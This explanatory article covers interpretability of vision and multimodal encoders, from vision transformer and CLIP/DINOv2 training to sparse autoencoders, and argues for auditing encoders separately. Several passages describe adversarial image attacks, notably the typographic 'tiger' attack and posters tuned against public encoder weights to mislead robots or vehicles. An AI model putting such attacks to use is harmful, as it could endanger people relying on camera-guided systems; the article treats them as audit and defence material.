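# Interpretability of Vision and Multimodal Encoders as a Safety Problem

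## How a vision encoder turns an image into something an agent can use

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into vectors (ordered lists of numbers) that other systems can use. Chatbots that answer questions about photographs, software agents that work from screenshots and robots that steer by camera usually contain one. The language model or controller behind the encoder receives these vectors instead of the image, so whatever the encoder drops or distorts is hard to correct later. Interpretability is the study of what such a network computes internally, that is, which properties of the image its vectors carry and which of those properties drive the output. It matters for safety because encoders pick up cues that nobody intended. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) shows a simple typographic attack, in which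 writing the word "tiger" on an ordinary photograph can pull the encoder's label towards tiger.

### From pixels to tokens

Most current encoders are vision transformers. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) adapted this design from language models in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, making as few changes as possible. The network cuts a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, which gives a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. In general, an image of H × W pixels with patches of P × P pixels gives N = HW/P² patches. Each 16 × 16 patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A trained matrix turns these values into a vector of fixed width, and the network adds a second trained vector that marks the patch's position.

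The running vector for a patch is called its patch token. The network places one more token in front of the 196 patch tokens. This is the CLS token (short for "class"), which doesn't correspond to any part of the image. It starts out the same for every image and gradually builds up a summary of the image as it passes through the network's layers.

All 197 tokens then pass through a stack of layers: 12 in the "Base" size, 24 in "Large", 32 in "Huge". A layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. It contains several attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes, for every token, a set of weights over all the tokens and returns a weighted average of vectors derived from them. This is how a patch showing an ear can come to carry something about the patch showing a tail. The MLP block (multilayer perceptron, two matrix multiplications with a non-linear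 function between them) works on each token separately. Writing z for the tokens and l for the layer number:

z′(l) = Attention(Norm(z(l−1))) + z(l−1)

z(l) = MLP(Norm(z′(l))) + z′(l)

Norm only rescales the vectors. The plus signs matter more, because they mean that each block adds to a token's vector instead of overwriting it. The vector after the last layer therefore equals the starting vector plus everything the blocks added. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An attention block's contribution is itself a sum over its heads, so researchers can compute exactly what a single head added to the final vector, and remove it to see what changes (an ablation). A head's direct contribution is not its whole effect, because later blocks respond to what earlier ones added.

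### Training with captions: CLIP

The architecture says little about what the vectors will come to represent. That depends on training, and two recipes dominate.

OpenAI's CLIP set the pattern for the first. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet by searching for 500,000 query terms and keeping at most 20,000 pairs for each. They trained two networks side by side, an image encoder f and a text encoder g, both ending in a linear projection into one shared space. An image I and a text t each become a vector there, called an embedding, and the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings measures how well they match:

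sim(I, t) = ⟨f(I), g(t)⟩ / (‖f(I)‖ ‖g(t)‖)

The numerator is the inner product of the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

One training step takes a batch of N image-caption pairs, 32,768 in CLIP's case, and computes all N × N similarities. N of these pairings are real, and the other N² − N, about a billion, are wrong. The loss treats each image as a multiple-choice question over all the captions in the batch, does the same for each caption over all the images, and averages the two. Training therefore pulls the embeddings of matching pairs together and pushes the rest apart. A learned scale multiplies the similarities before a softmax turns them into probabilities, and Radford and colleagues capped that scale at 100 to keep training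 stable. At the cap, a small difference in angle can decide the answer, because a caption whose cosine is 0.05 higher than a rival's gets e⁵, or roughly 150, times the rival's probability.

The team first trained a model to predict the exact words of each caption. It learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a crude baseline that predicted only which words occur. Switching the baseline to the matching task made it another four times as efficient. But matching also rewards the use of anything in the picture that helps to pick out its caption among 32,768, and printed words presumably often help a great deal. Radford and colleagues list reading text among the skills that CLIP acquired without being trained specifically for them.

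A trained CLIP can classify images into categories for which it never had a labelled training set. Put each class name c into a template such as "A photo of a c", encode the resulting texts, and choose the class whose text embedding lies closest to the image:

predicted class = argmax over c of sim(I, "A photo of a c")

This is zero-shot classification. On ImageNet, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, an older image classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on. Changing the categories only requires new text. But the argmax always returns something from the list, so if the list contains only cat breeds, CLIP will label a photograph of a bicycle as a cat breed.

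Google's SigLIP and SigLIP 2, which many of the models below use, are also CLIP-style encoders. They replace CLIP's multiple-choice loss with one that scores each image-text pair separately as a match or a mismatch.

### Training without captions: DINOv2

A caption such as "dog on a beach" leaves out the dog's outline and its distance from the water. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) argue against training with text because captions only approximate what an image contains, so fine detail may never appear in the vectors. Their encoder, from Meta, is self-supervised, meaning it learns from images alone.

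The method gives two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, different crops of the same image. Each copy turns its CLS token into scores over a set of learned, unnamed categories, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities, p(s) for the student and p(t) for the teacher. The student's loss is −Σ p(t) log p(s), which is smallest when its probabilities equal the teacher's. Since the crops differ, the student can match the teacher only by representing what the crops share. The teacher's weights are a slowly updated moving average of the student's. For a second loss, training hides some image patches from the student, which must match the teacher's scores for them. Oquab and colleagues started from 1.2 billion web images and kept those that resembled images in curated collections, ending with 142 million.

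In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a larger successor to DINOv2, with 7 billion parameters, and distilled it into smaller models for general use. They found that the patch tokens of large models got worse during long training runs even while the whole-image summary did well, so they added a training phase to prevent this.

CLIP and DINOv2 differ in two practical ways for someone inspecting an encoder. DINOv2 has no text encoder, so it cannot do zero-shot classification unless someone later aligns it with language, and a researcher cannot name an internal direction by looking up the nearest text. DINOv2 also trains its patch tokens directly through a second loss, whereas CLIP's vision transformer uses only the final CLS token in its loss and trains the patch tokens indirectly, through the information they pass to that token.

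### Who reads which token

An encoder's output has three main uses, and they do not all draw on the same tokens.

A classifier uses the CLS token. In CLIP, the final CLS token goes through the projection and into the argmax above. With DINOv2, users typically train a small linear classifier on the frozen vectors. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026), a paper on a small security model, notes that one common SigLIP version, by contrast, outputs 729 patch vectors and no CLS token. A pooling head on top combines the patch vectors into a single embedding, which the classifier uses in place of a CLS token.

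A vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also receives images, generally uses the patch tokens. In Google's Gemma 3, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes it, a SigLIP encoder splits an image of 896 × 896 pixels into a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches. Average pooling shrinks the grid to 16 × 16, so each of the remaining 256 vectors averages sixteen patches, an area of 56 × 56 pixels. A linear projection gives these "visual tokens" the same width as the language model's own vectors, and they go into the prompt. The language model then treats them like the embedding of any other token, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. The whole-image summary is not used. *Granite Embedding Vision R2* (2026) describes an IBM model for searching document pages that uses SigLIP 2 without the pooling head, which produces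 that summary.

Some language models receive features from earlier layers of the vision encoder as well as the final one. In Qwen3-VL, the usual route is through a two-layer MLP that merges each 2 × 2 block of patch vectors into one visual token. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains that the model also takes features from three different depths of the encoder and adds them to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers. Inspecting only the encoder's last layer would therefore miss part of what the language model receives.

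A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Many VLAs are VLMs with further training on robot data, so they also receive images as patch tokens. OpenVLA, an open model that Kim and colleagues released in 2024, joins the patch vectors of SigLIP and DINOv2 and passes them to a language model that produces the movement commands. A robot has to know where objects are, and patch tokens keep location information that a single summary vector may blur. Siméoni and colleagues also list robotics among the fields that use these "dense", patch-level features.

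A finding about the CLS token may not apply to the patch tokens. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), a software toolkit for looking inside vision transformers, reports that in CLIP's deeper layers the CLS token draws on a growing number of distinct features while the patch tokens draw on fewer, as information moves from the patches into the CLS token. Zero-shot classification tests what the CLS token carries, so a repair tested this way may leave a VLM or a robot that reads the patch tokens as exposed as before.

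### Encoders in current open models

*Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) says that CLIP has arguably become the default visual component of multimodal language models. That is largely true of the open models of 2025 and 2026, if CLIP's SigLIP descendants count. The details below on Gemma 3 and InternVL3 come from *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026). Those on Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 come from the developers' reports, which for Gemma 4 is the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026).

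| Open model | Vision encoder | Encoder weights while the language model trains |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | SigLIP, 400 million parameters | frozen |
| InternVL3-14B | InternViT, 300 million | trained jointly |
| Qwen3-VL | SigLIP 2, 300 or 400 million | frozen in a first stage, then trained |
| Gemma 4 (all sizes but 12B) | vision transformer, 150 or 550 million | frozen |
| Gemma 4 12B | none | – |

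The last column shows which weights an inspector should examine. In Gemma 3, the encoder stayed fixed while the language model was trained to use it. Qwen3-VL's encoder started as a public SigLIP 2 checkpoint but was then trained at length, so a study of the original checkpoint describes an earlier version of the network in use.

Self-supervised encoders are rarer in VLMs. The Chinese company StepFun compared DINOv3 with a language-aligned encoder of the same size, and its *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) concludes from DINOv3's slow convergence that alignment with language is still a prerequisite for efficient training. That conclusion may be too strong. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), Brown, Hoang and colleagues trained every part of their models from scratch on common data, using a language model of 1.7 billion parameters. A self-supervised encoder did about as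 well as caption-trained ones, provided its pretraining took no more than 15% of the total computing budget. An encoder with no pretraining also did about as well. They report that Moonshot's Kimi K3 already trains its encoder from scratch together with the language model.

Gemma 4 12B has no separate encoder. It cuts the image into patches of 48 × 48 pixels, and a single matrix of 35 million parameters maps them directly into the language model's input. It is unclear whether this design will spread. In Brown and colleagues' runs, models without an encoder needed about three times the computation to reach the same score on visual questions. Thinking Machines released Inkling without an encoder but gave its successor, Inkling 2 Small, one with 292 million parameters. A model without an encoder still has to encode the image. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) interfered with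 Gemma 4 12B's image tokens layer by layer and found that the output depends strongly on them through layer 22, near the middle of the network. The early layers behave like an encoder, but no clear boundary separates them from the rest of the model, so an inspector still has to examine the encoding and has no obvious place to start.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron in an encoder is a single number in one of its internal vectors. An obvious way to inspect the encoder is to collect the images that activate each neuron most strongly, but these images often have nothing in common. One neuron may respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity, which Joseph and colleagues found in neurons of CLIP.

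The standard explanation is that networks represent more features than they have neurons. A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can use those extra directions to represent more features, though these features interfere with each other somewhat. This is called superposition.

A toy example of superposition puts three concepts into two dimensions as arrows 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When one concept is present, the inner product is 1 with its own arrow and −0.5 with each of the others, which identifies the concept. Yet the first coordinate, or first "neuron", changes with all three concepts, so it doesn't represent any one of them. If all three concepts appear at once at equal strength, the arrows sum to zero and the concepts can't be recovered. Superposition is therefore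 useful only when few concepts are present at a time.

The linear representation hypothesis assumes that this picture applies generally to activations, the vectors inside the network. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang et al., 2025), a study of DINOv2, gives the hypothesis three conditions. Every activation is a weighted sum of directions from a fixed set; the set holds far more directions than the vector has coordinates, all nearly at right angles to one another; and each activation uses only a few of them. Researchers usually add that each direction stands for a concept, a property that people can recognise and name, but this could be false even where the three conditions hold.

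If the hypothesis is right, interpreting an encoder means recovering that set of directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few of those directions. It is still unclear how well the hypothesis holds. Fel and colleagues used it as a working baseline for DINOv2 but had reservations, because the representations were partly dense, not sparse as the hypothesis requires, and the recovered directions were less close to perpendicular than it requires.

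## Does the vision encoder need a safety audit of its own?

Sparse autoencoders, like most tools for looking inside transformers, became popular through work on language models. Someone auditing a vision-language model might therefore first consider the easier option of running those tools only on the language model and trusting the encoder without inspecting it. Whether that is enough depends on how much the tools can reveal about the encoder and what they would miss.

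In March 2024, Sonia Joseph, who leads the work on Prisma, announced the toolkit in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (Joseph, 2024), a post written in collaboration with Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a network does by the computations inside it. Joseph called building up this research outside language "crucial for safety and alignment", since advanced AI will handle images as well as text. One commenter objected to "crucial", and another suggested that it might be easier to learn how networks work from images than from text. They were mostly debating where researchers should spend their time, so only some of their arguments bear on the narrower question of whether an auditor should examine the vision encoder separately.

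### How much of the language toolkit carries over

Much of language-model interpretability carries over to vision encoders because the architectures are so similar. Joseph showed several language techniques working on images, including activation patching, which copies an internal value from one run of the network into another to see whether the output changes. Patching a single attention head (head 4 of layer 11) at the CLS token switched a prediction from tabby cat to Border Collie. Joseph left open whether that head does the same job in other pictures of cats and dogs.

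The logit lens carried over less well. It feeds a vector from the middle of the network into the final classifier, skipping the remaining layers. Joseph applied it to every patch token of a transformer trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, using a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet. At the last layer, patches on the cat came out as "cat" and patches on the toilet as "toilet", even though training had scored only the CLS token. Earlier layers were harder to read. Just before the ninth block, the lens returned "dog" for the cat, and one block later it returned "cat". When a reader commented on the poor early readings, Joseph replied that the layers might not share a common set of directions, so the results could be misleading until someone checked them with a lens trained separately for each layer. This matters for an audit because the lens returns a label whether or not the label is meaningful.

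*Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models*, a 2025 review published through the ICLR machine-learning conference, covers probing, activation patching, the logit lens, sparse autoencoders and automated explanation. An auditor can therefore start from existing methods. But the settings used for language models may not carry over to vision, and an audit of the language model may not find the encoder's faults. Joseph and colleagues found, for instance, that sparse autoencoders for vision can be far less sparse than those for language.

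### The case for a separate audit

Joseph's post lists several differences between vision and language, beginning with attention. A language model masks its attention so that each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. With n tokens, this permits n(n+1)/2 of the n² possible links. A vision transformer has no mask, so a head with 197 tokens can use all 38,809 links instead of the 19,503 that a mask would permit.

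The loss of order matters more than the doubling. In a language model, the fifth word's vector cannot depend on the ninth word, so a researcher tracing an effect can rule out many routes from the start. In a vision transformer, information about a bird can move to a patch of sky in one layer, and some of it can move back in the next. Some findings about language models also have no clear meaning for images. For example, induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it, but a grid of patches has no obvious order to define "after".

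Images are also harder to experiment on than text. A researcher can test whether a language model uses a name by swapping it for another and leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. It is harder to change one thing in a photograph without disturbing anything else. In the talk abstract *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rudman attributes the neglect of multimodal models to a lack of good ways to corrupt images for causal tests, and introduces a method called NOTICE to supply one. Better methods seem able to reduce this obstacle, and it is no reason to leave the encoder out of an audit.

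The missing vocabulary may be harder to get around. A language model has a fixed list of tokens, about 50,000 in Joseph's example, and a researcher can compare an internal vector with all of them. An image encoder has no such list. A yellow patch on a goldfinch might stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". Researchers can use ImageNet's classes as a makeshift vocabulary, but they can fit badly. In Joseph's examples, the lens labelled the centre of a green apple "bagel" and some children "abaya", a kind of robe, a label Joseph thought might reflect the children's ethnicity. An auditor who sees only "bagel" can't tell whether the network confused two foods or the list had no better word for that patch. CLIP's text encoder accepts any phrase as a label, but a researcher still has to think of the right phrase.

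The difficulty may be greater for self-supervised encoders. In the discussion below the post, Joseph suggested that DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, is free of many human biases but may divide up the world in ways people have no words for. Joseph called this lack of language bias "either a safety issue or a superpower", depending on the context, and described the wider argument as an intuition still to be formalised. Fel and colleagues reported that DINOv2 fits the linear representation hypothesis imperfectly, but this supports the idea only indirectly, because the imperfect fit could come from a limitation of the method.

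A more practical reason for a separate audit is that the rest of the system has to work with whatever the encoder provides. Write the system's output as

a = g(f(I), t)

where f is the encoder, I the image, t the instruction and g everything after the encoder. If two images give exactly the same vectors, so that f(I₁) = f(I₂), then the output is the same for both, whatever g is. No safety training of the language model can change that. Exact matches are rare, but when two images land very close together, g has only a small difference to work with. Rudman describes something like this: the encoders in multimodal models place geometrically different shapes in the same regions of their vector space, and the full models score close to zero at counting the sides of abstract shapes. The overlap is a plausible cause of the failure, though a language model might miscount the sides even with good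 information about the shape.

Sometimes the encoder passes wrong information to the language model. In the "tiger" attack, the language model receives tiger-like features with nothing to mark them as wrong. It may still detect a conflict with the other patches or with the user's question. If it doesn't, it will treat the error as a fact about the scene. When a drone or driverless car reads a misleading sign, such an error can affect how the vehicle moves.

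Tools for inspecting the language model can catch some of this, but only late in the model's processing. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) examines the adapter (the projection between encoder and language model). The adapter feeds into the start of the language model, but the visual information lines up with the model's own features only in the middle and late layers. An auditor who looks for a visual concept in the early layers and finds nothing therefore can't conclude that the encoder missed it. If the concept is absent from the late layers too, the encoder may have dropped it or the language model may have failed to pick it up, and the auditor has to examine the encoder to tell which.

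Reuse of the same encoder strengthens the case for a separate audit. Gemma 3, OpenVLA and IBM's document-search model all use a version of SigLIP, so anyone who finds a weakness in the public weights has reason to try it against all three. For the same reason, developers could share the cost of one thorough inspection. This argument was somewhat weaker by 2026, because some developers, such as those of Qwen3-VL, train their copy further and others don't use a separate encoder.

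### The objection that nothing works yet

The commenter who objected to "crucial" called research on images a reasonable "research diversification bet", but argued that mechanistic interpretability hadn't yet done anything useful in any domain, so it was odd to call expansion into new ones essential. The commenter compared this to arguing that fusion researchers mustn't study only how to build plants in the United States because many countries will eventually need them, when nobody has a working fusion plant anywhere. The commenter agreed that researchers should check whether images pose some special obstacle, but saw little reason to expect methods good enough for language to fail on vision.

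Others had already raised similar doubts. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue from December 2023, opens with the position that existing work explained too little of models' performance to be useful, although it was hard to be confident that a new field would fail. In the comments on Joseph's post, another reader defended the research as a way to understand models and cited the explanation of in-context learning (a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt) as a success. Others doubted that anyone had fully explained it. The sceptical commenter wanted a method to beat existing ones at some specific task, at least in a test bed, and thought that interpretability in the broad sense often did this but that the mechanistic kind "basically never does". Joseph mostly agreed and said the comment might change how the project was presented.

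The fusion comparison works well for research budgets but less well for audits. A country without fusion power can use other power stations, whereas a company shipping a camera-guided robot has already put an encoder in it. The objection limits what an auditor may claim from mechanistic tools, but the encoder can still be the system's weak point while those tools are immature. An auditor can also use behavioural tests and simple classifiers trained on the encoder's vectors.

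Vision also offers the kind of test bed the commenter asked for. Joseph's post cites work by Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), who identified the roles of individual attention heads in CLIP and used this to remove heads tied to spurious cues. The effect of this repair is easy to measure by testing accuracy on images where the cue misleads. To fully meet the commenter's standard, the repair would also have to beat simpler fixes, such as retraining a classifier on better-balanced data.

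Doubts about the field as a whole remained in 2026. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), including Nanda, write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that many problems must be solved before many of the practical benefits can be realised. *Principled Interpretability in Vision Models*, a 2026 conference tutorial, describes a fragmented field with no standardised evaluation. Joseph and colleagues, however, attribute the slow progress in vision to a shortage of accessible software and pretrained weights, and Prisma now gives access to more than 75 models. Their explanation doesn't settle the dispute, because a field can lag for lack of software without posing a fundamentally different problem. Calling mechanistic work on vision "crucial" still seems too strong, but the case for inspecting the encoder by some means is much better supported.

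### Images as the easier place to learn

A different commenter wanted more research on image models for the sake of interpretability in general. The commenter argued that Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text, does impressive things but is tiny next to a language model of comparable ability, so there is less to explain. The commenter also argued that researchers know what some image models should produce. An image autoencoder, which compresses a picture and then rebuilds it, should return the picture it received, whereas nobody knows the ideal probability for each possible next word in a text.

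The commenter also suspected that researchers tend to pick a concept that already has a name and search a language model for it, so they may overlook useful concepts that have no name. Pictures come with far fewer ready-made categories, so working on them might force researchers to learn how to handle unnamed concepts. Joseph went further and suggested that language might be a special case of perception, much as ordinary algebra is a special case of abstract algebra.

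The point about known answers applies only loosely to encoders, because a photograph of a dog has no correct CLIP embedding. The commenter was mainly thinking of models that generate or rebuild images. An auditor can still use the idea by rendering artificial scenes and changing one detail at a time, such as a person's jacket. This also makes it easier to corrupt images cleanly. The argument's forecast about research has had limited support so far. Early work on image classifiers, which found detectors for things like floppy ears, did come before much of the work on language models. Since then, many methods have moved from language models to vision, and Joseph based Prisma on TransformerLens, a library for language models. The warning about unnamed concepts is more useful to an auditor, because a list of labelled features may leave out whatever nobody could label.

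### The questions an audit should answer

Tools for language models can examine part of what the encoder does, but an auditor needs separate evidence for the rest. Four questions cover what that evidence should show, and a hospital delivery robot that has to stop for people serves as the example.

1. What does the encoder respond to? The auditor needs to know which properties of a scene survive in the vectors that the robot's controller actually receives, which may be patch tokens from several layers. If a person crouching behind a trolley gives nearly the same vectors as an empty corridor, later components have little chance of telling them apart.

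2. What can an outsider make it respond to? Anyone who can tape a notice to a wall controls part of the robot's input. The auditor should try written words, posters and pictures that an attacker has tuned against public encoder weights, and record how much access each attack requires.

3. Which cues are accidental? If nearly everyone in the training footage wore hospital scrubs, the encoder may have come to treat scrubs as the sign of a person. Average accuracy can hide this, so the auditor should test visitors in dark coats separately.

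4. What reaches the action? The encoder may carry a cue that the controller ignores. To find out, the auditor can remove the cue from the vectors and see whether the robot still stops. If nothing changes across a wide range of scenes, the cue is a lower priority for this robot, though another product with the same encoder may depend on it.

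## Training a sparse dictionary on an encoder's activations

To learn what an encoder responds to, an auditor needs a list of the properties its vectors carry. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can supply a draft of that list. It learns a set of directions, called its dictionary, and a feature is one of these directions together with how strongly it fires. The auditor collects activations from a chosen layer and token type, sets the dictionary's size and sparsity, and trains the SAE. The auditor then checks how well it reconstructs activations held out from training.

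Training settings can change the dictionary considerably. Joseph and colleagues trained two dictionaries on the same layer of CLIP, changing only the strength of one penalty. One used an average of 57 features per token, and the other used 598.

### What the autoencoder computes

An SAE has an encoder matrix E, a decoder matrix D and two trained offsets, b and c. In the form that Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use, it turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths h and then into a reconstruction x̂:

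h = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dh + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or positive. Each column of D is one dictionary direction, and the reconstruction adds up these directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ h(j)

The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction. The sum over all features j, called the L1 penalty, pushes strengths towards zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

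Without the sparsity penalty, a wide dictionary could copy its input. Two features per coordinate are enough, one for the positive part and one for the negative part, so an activation with 768 coordinates would take 1,536 features. The reconstruction would be perfect, but the features would only show the auditor the values of the original neurons.

The quantity of interest is L0, the number of active features. L0 changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Stevens and colleagues therefore train with L1 and use L0 to choose among the finished models. For a single feature with true strength s, the loss is smallest at h = s − λ/2, so the L1 penalty makes the model underestimate every feature's strength and sets those weaker than λ/2 to zero. Joseph and colleagues also fix each direction at length 1. Otherwise, training could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction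 by halving all the strengths and doubling the lengths of all the directions.

A value of λ copied from another study may not be suitable, because its effect depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying all activations by 10 multiplies the squared error by 100 but the penalty only by 10, so the same λ enforces much less sparsity. Stevens and colleagues reduce this problem by subtracting the mean activation and scaling every vector to length 1. *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test* (2026) uses λ = 0.1 for several video models and DINOv2, whereas many of Joseph and colleagues' CLIP dictionaries use values near 0.00001. The video study also stores activations in 16-bit numbers but trains in 32-bit, because training in 16-bit breaks down. It fixed all its settings in advance. This is good practice for auditors, who might otherwise keep the dictionary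 that happens to give the most appealing features.

### Which images, layer and tokens

Most published dictionaries for vision encoders are trained on ImageNet photographs, which can limit the features they learn. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on ImageNet and linear classifiers on the SAE features. For DINOv2, replacing the original vectors with SAE features raised accuracy on a set of difficult natural photographs from 58.2% to 61.8%, but lowered it on paintings, cartoons and sculptures from 75.2% to 66.3%. Perhaps the dictionary lacked good directions for what matters in artworks. The training data for a dictionary used to inspect a hospital robot should therefore include footage from the robot's own cameras, including rare scenes.

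An auditor should start with the layer whose output the rest of the system uses. If a language model takes patch tokens from the second-last layer, the auditor needs a dictionary there, and dictionaries in earlier layers can show where a feature first appears. Early layers may be less useful for finding whole-image concepts. Olson and colleagues trained on the CLS token of each of the 40 layers of a large DINOv2 and found little feature activity in the early ones. At layer 24, most features fired either for a single ImageNet class or for many unrelated classes. By layer 36, each of 90 features matched a complete family of classes, such as whales or woodwind instruments.

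Dictionary settings may need to be retuned at each layer. *D-Scope* (2026) reports this for diffusion transformers, which generate images. At layer 2 of one model, 12.5% of an L1 dictionary's features had usable visual evidence, compared with 0.5% for two dictionaries with a different sparsity rule. With the same training recipe across layers, the share of features with usable evidence fell from 75.5% at layer 8 to 52.2% at layer 14, then rose to 99.5% at layer 26.

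The type of token used for training determines what a dictionary's features can describe. If it is trained only on CLS tokens, they describe the image summary that a zero-shot classifier uses. Training on patch tokens also shows where in the image each feature fires, which an auditor of a VLM or a robot usually needs to know. Patch tokens provide far more training data too, because each image has many of them but only one CLS token.

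The share of dictionary features that ever fire also changes differently with depth for the two kinds of token. In the CLS-only L1 dictionaries that Joseph and colleagues released with Prisma, only 2.8% of features ever fired at layer 1 of CLIP, but more than 99.9% did at layer 11, the last. This makes sense because the CLS token starts out identical for every image, so the early layers have little variety to decompose. For patch tokens, the share was 100% in several middle layers and 56% at the last. These opposite trends are consistent with information moving from the patches to the CLS token, but the L1 penalties varied between layers, and the patch dictionary at layer 10, with a much stronger penalty, kept every feature in use. An auditor can also train a separate dictionary on the output of each attention head to see which head a feature came from.

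### Dictionary size and the sparsity rule

Published dictionaries for vision encoders are often 8 to 64 times as wide as the activation. A larger dictionary can represent rarer things, but only if the data contain enough examples. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) trained on CLS tokens with 32 active features and measured the error on test images. On COCO, a varied set of everyday scenes, larger dictionaries consistently lowered the error. On CUB, a set of about 12,000 bird photographs, larger dictionaries raised the error for two of the three dictionary designs. With one CLS vector per photograph, CUB probably has too few vectors to train thousands of features.

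The main variants change how the SAE decides which features stay on, or what the features must achieve:

- TopK drops the L1 penalty. It keeps the k largest strengths for each token and sets the rest to zero. The auditor chooses the sparsity directly, and the penalty no longer shrinks the strengths. But a patch of empty sky gets the same k as a patch of crowded street.

- BatchTopK keeps the largest strengths across a whole batch, k times the number of tokens in it. The average is still k, but a crowded patch can use 30 features while the sky uses 2. In later use, a fixed threshold usually replaces the comparison within a batch, so that a token's features don't depend on which other images happen to accompany it.

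- Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries. The first 2,000 features, say, must reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 8,000, then all of them, and the loss adds up the errors: loss = Σ ‖x − x̂(m)‖², where x̂(m) uses only the first m features. This pushes general concepts into the early features and leaves details to the later ones.

Two other designs let the number of active features vary and shrink their strengths less. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and leaves strengths above it unchanged. A Gated SAE uses one calculation to decide whether a feature is on and another to set its strength. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) uses a function called sparsemax to adjust the number of active features to each input. The paper shows example images for CLIP, but its comparison across dictionary sizes uses text.

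For vision encoders, the choice of rule often matters less than expected. Olson and colleagues compared L1, TopK and Gated SAEs at three sizes and found that reconstruction error fell similarly for all of them and that the design made little difference to classification. BatchTopK is a reasonable first choice when patches differ greatly in how much they contain, and Matryoshka training is worth its extra complexity when the auditor needs general features such as "person" to be dependable.

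### Two dictionaries in numbers

Joseph and colleagues worked with CLIP ViT-B/32, which cuts an image of 224 × 224 pixels into a 7 × 7 grid. With the CLS token, that makes 50 vectors of 768 numbers per image. They widened each vector 64 times:

768 × 64 = 49,152 features

The encoder and decoder matrices together hold about 75 million weights, nearly as many as the vision transformer itself. One pass over ImageNet's 1.28 million images yields 64 million vectors per layer, or roughly 98 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers. At 4,096 vectors per batch, one pass takes about 15,600 training steps. The team initialized the encoder matrix as the transpose of the decoder matrix, raised the learning rate over the first 200 steps, and then lowered it gradually. They tried penalties from 10⁻¹² to 1 for the L1 version and k = 64, 128 and 256 for TopK.

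Fel and colleagues, in their study of DINOv2, chose a smaller dictionary and much stronger sparsity. Their encoder produces 261 tokens per image: 256 patches, one CLS token and four registers, which are extra tokens that belong to no patch. Each token again has 768 numbers. The dictionary has 32,000 features, and BatchTopK allows an average of 8 per token:

8 × 261 = 2,088 active entries per image, out of 32,000 × 261 ≈ 8.4 million

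The dictionary approximates a typical DINOv2 token as a sum of eight directions. After 50 passes over the data, it reconstructed more than 88% of the variance, leaving the rest as error.

An auditor may not have to train a dictionary, because the Prisma toolkit includes more than 80 sets of trained weights, covering all layers of CLIP ViT-B/32 and of a base-size DINO. For CLIP, users can choose dictionaries for the CLS token, the patches or both. Prisma can also be used to train new L1, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs. Olson and colleagues used another open library, SAELens, and Stevens and colleagues released code that works with any vision transformer. Each set of ready-made weights was trained on one encoder checkpoint, so an auditor who applies them to a further-trained copy, such as the encoder in Qwen3-VL, should at least measure again how well they reconstruct its activations.

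### How many features should be active?

Joseph and colleagues compared their L1 dictionaries for CLIP with open ones for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. A CLIP patch token typically had 300 to 700 active features, whereas a GPT-2 token had 20 to 50. Patches near the centre of the image had more active features than those at the edge, through to the final layer. This may reflect ImageNet as much as CLIP, since photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. The CLS token's count was closer to that of a text token in early layers, then became much higher from about layers 6 and 7.

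In the Prisma paper, Joseph and colleagues offer four possible explanations for the gap. Images may be denser than text. CLIP represents an image with only 50 tokens, while GPT-2 can use up to 1,024 for a text, so each image token may have to carry more information. CLS and patch tokens also do different jobs. Finally, the training methods come from language models and may work poorly on images. Their TopK dictionaries with 64 or 128 active features still contained features that fired for unrelated things, so they suggest vision may need a higher k.

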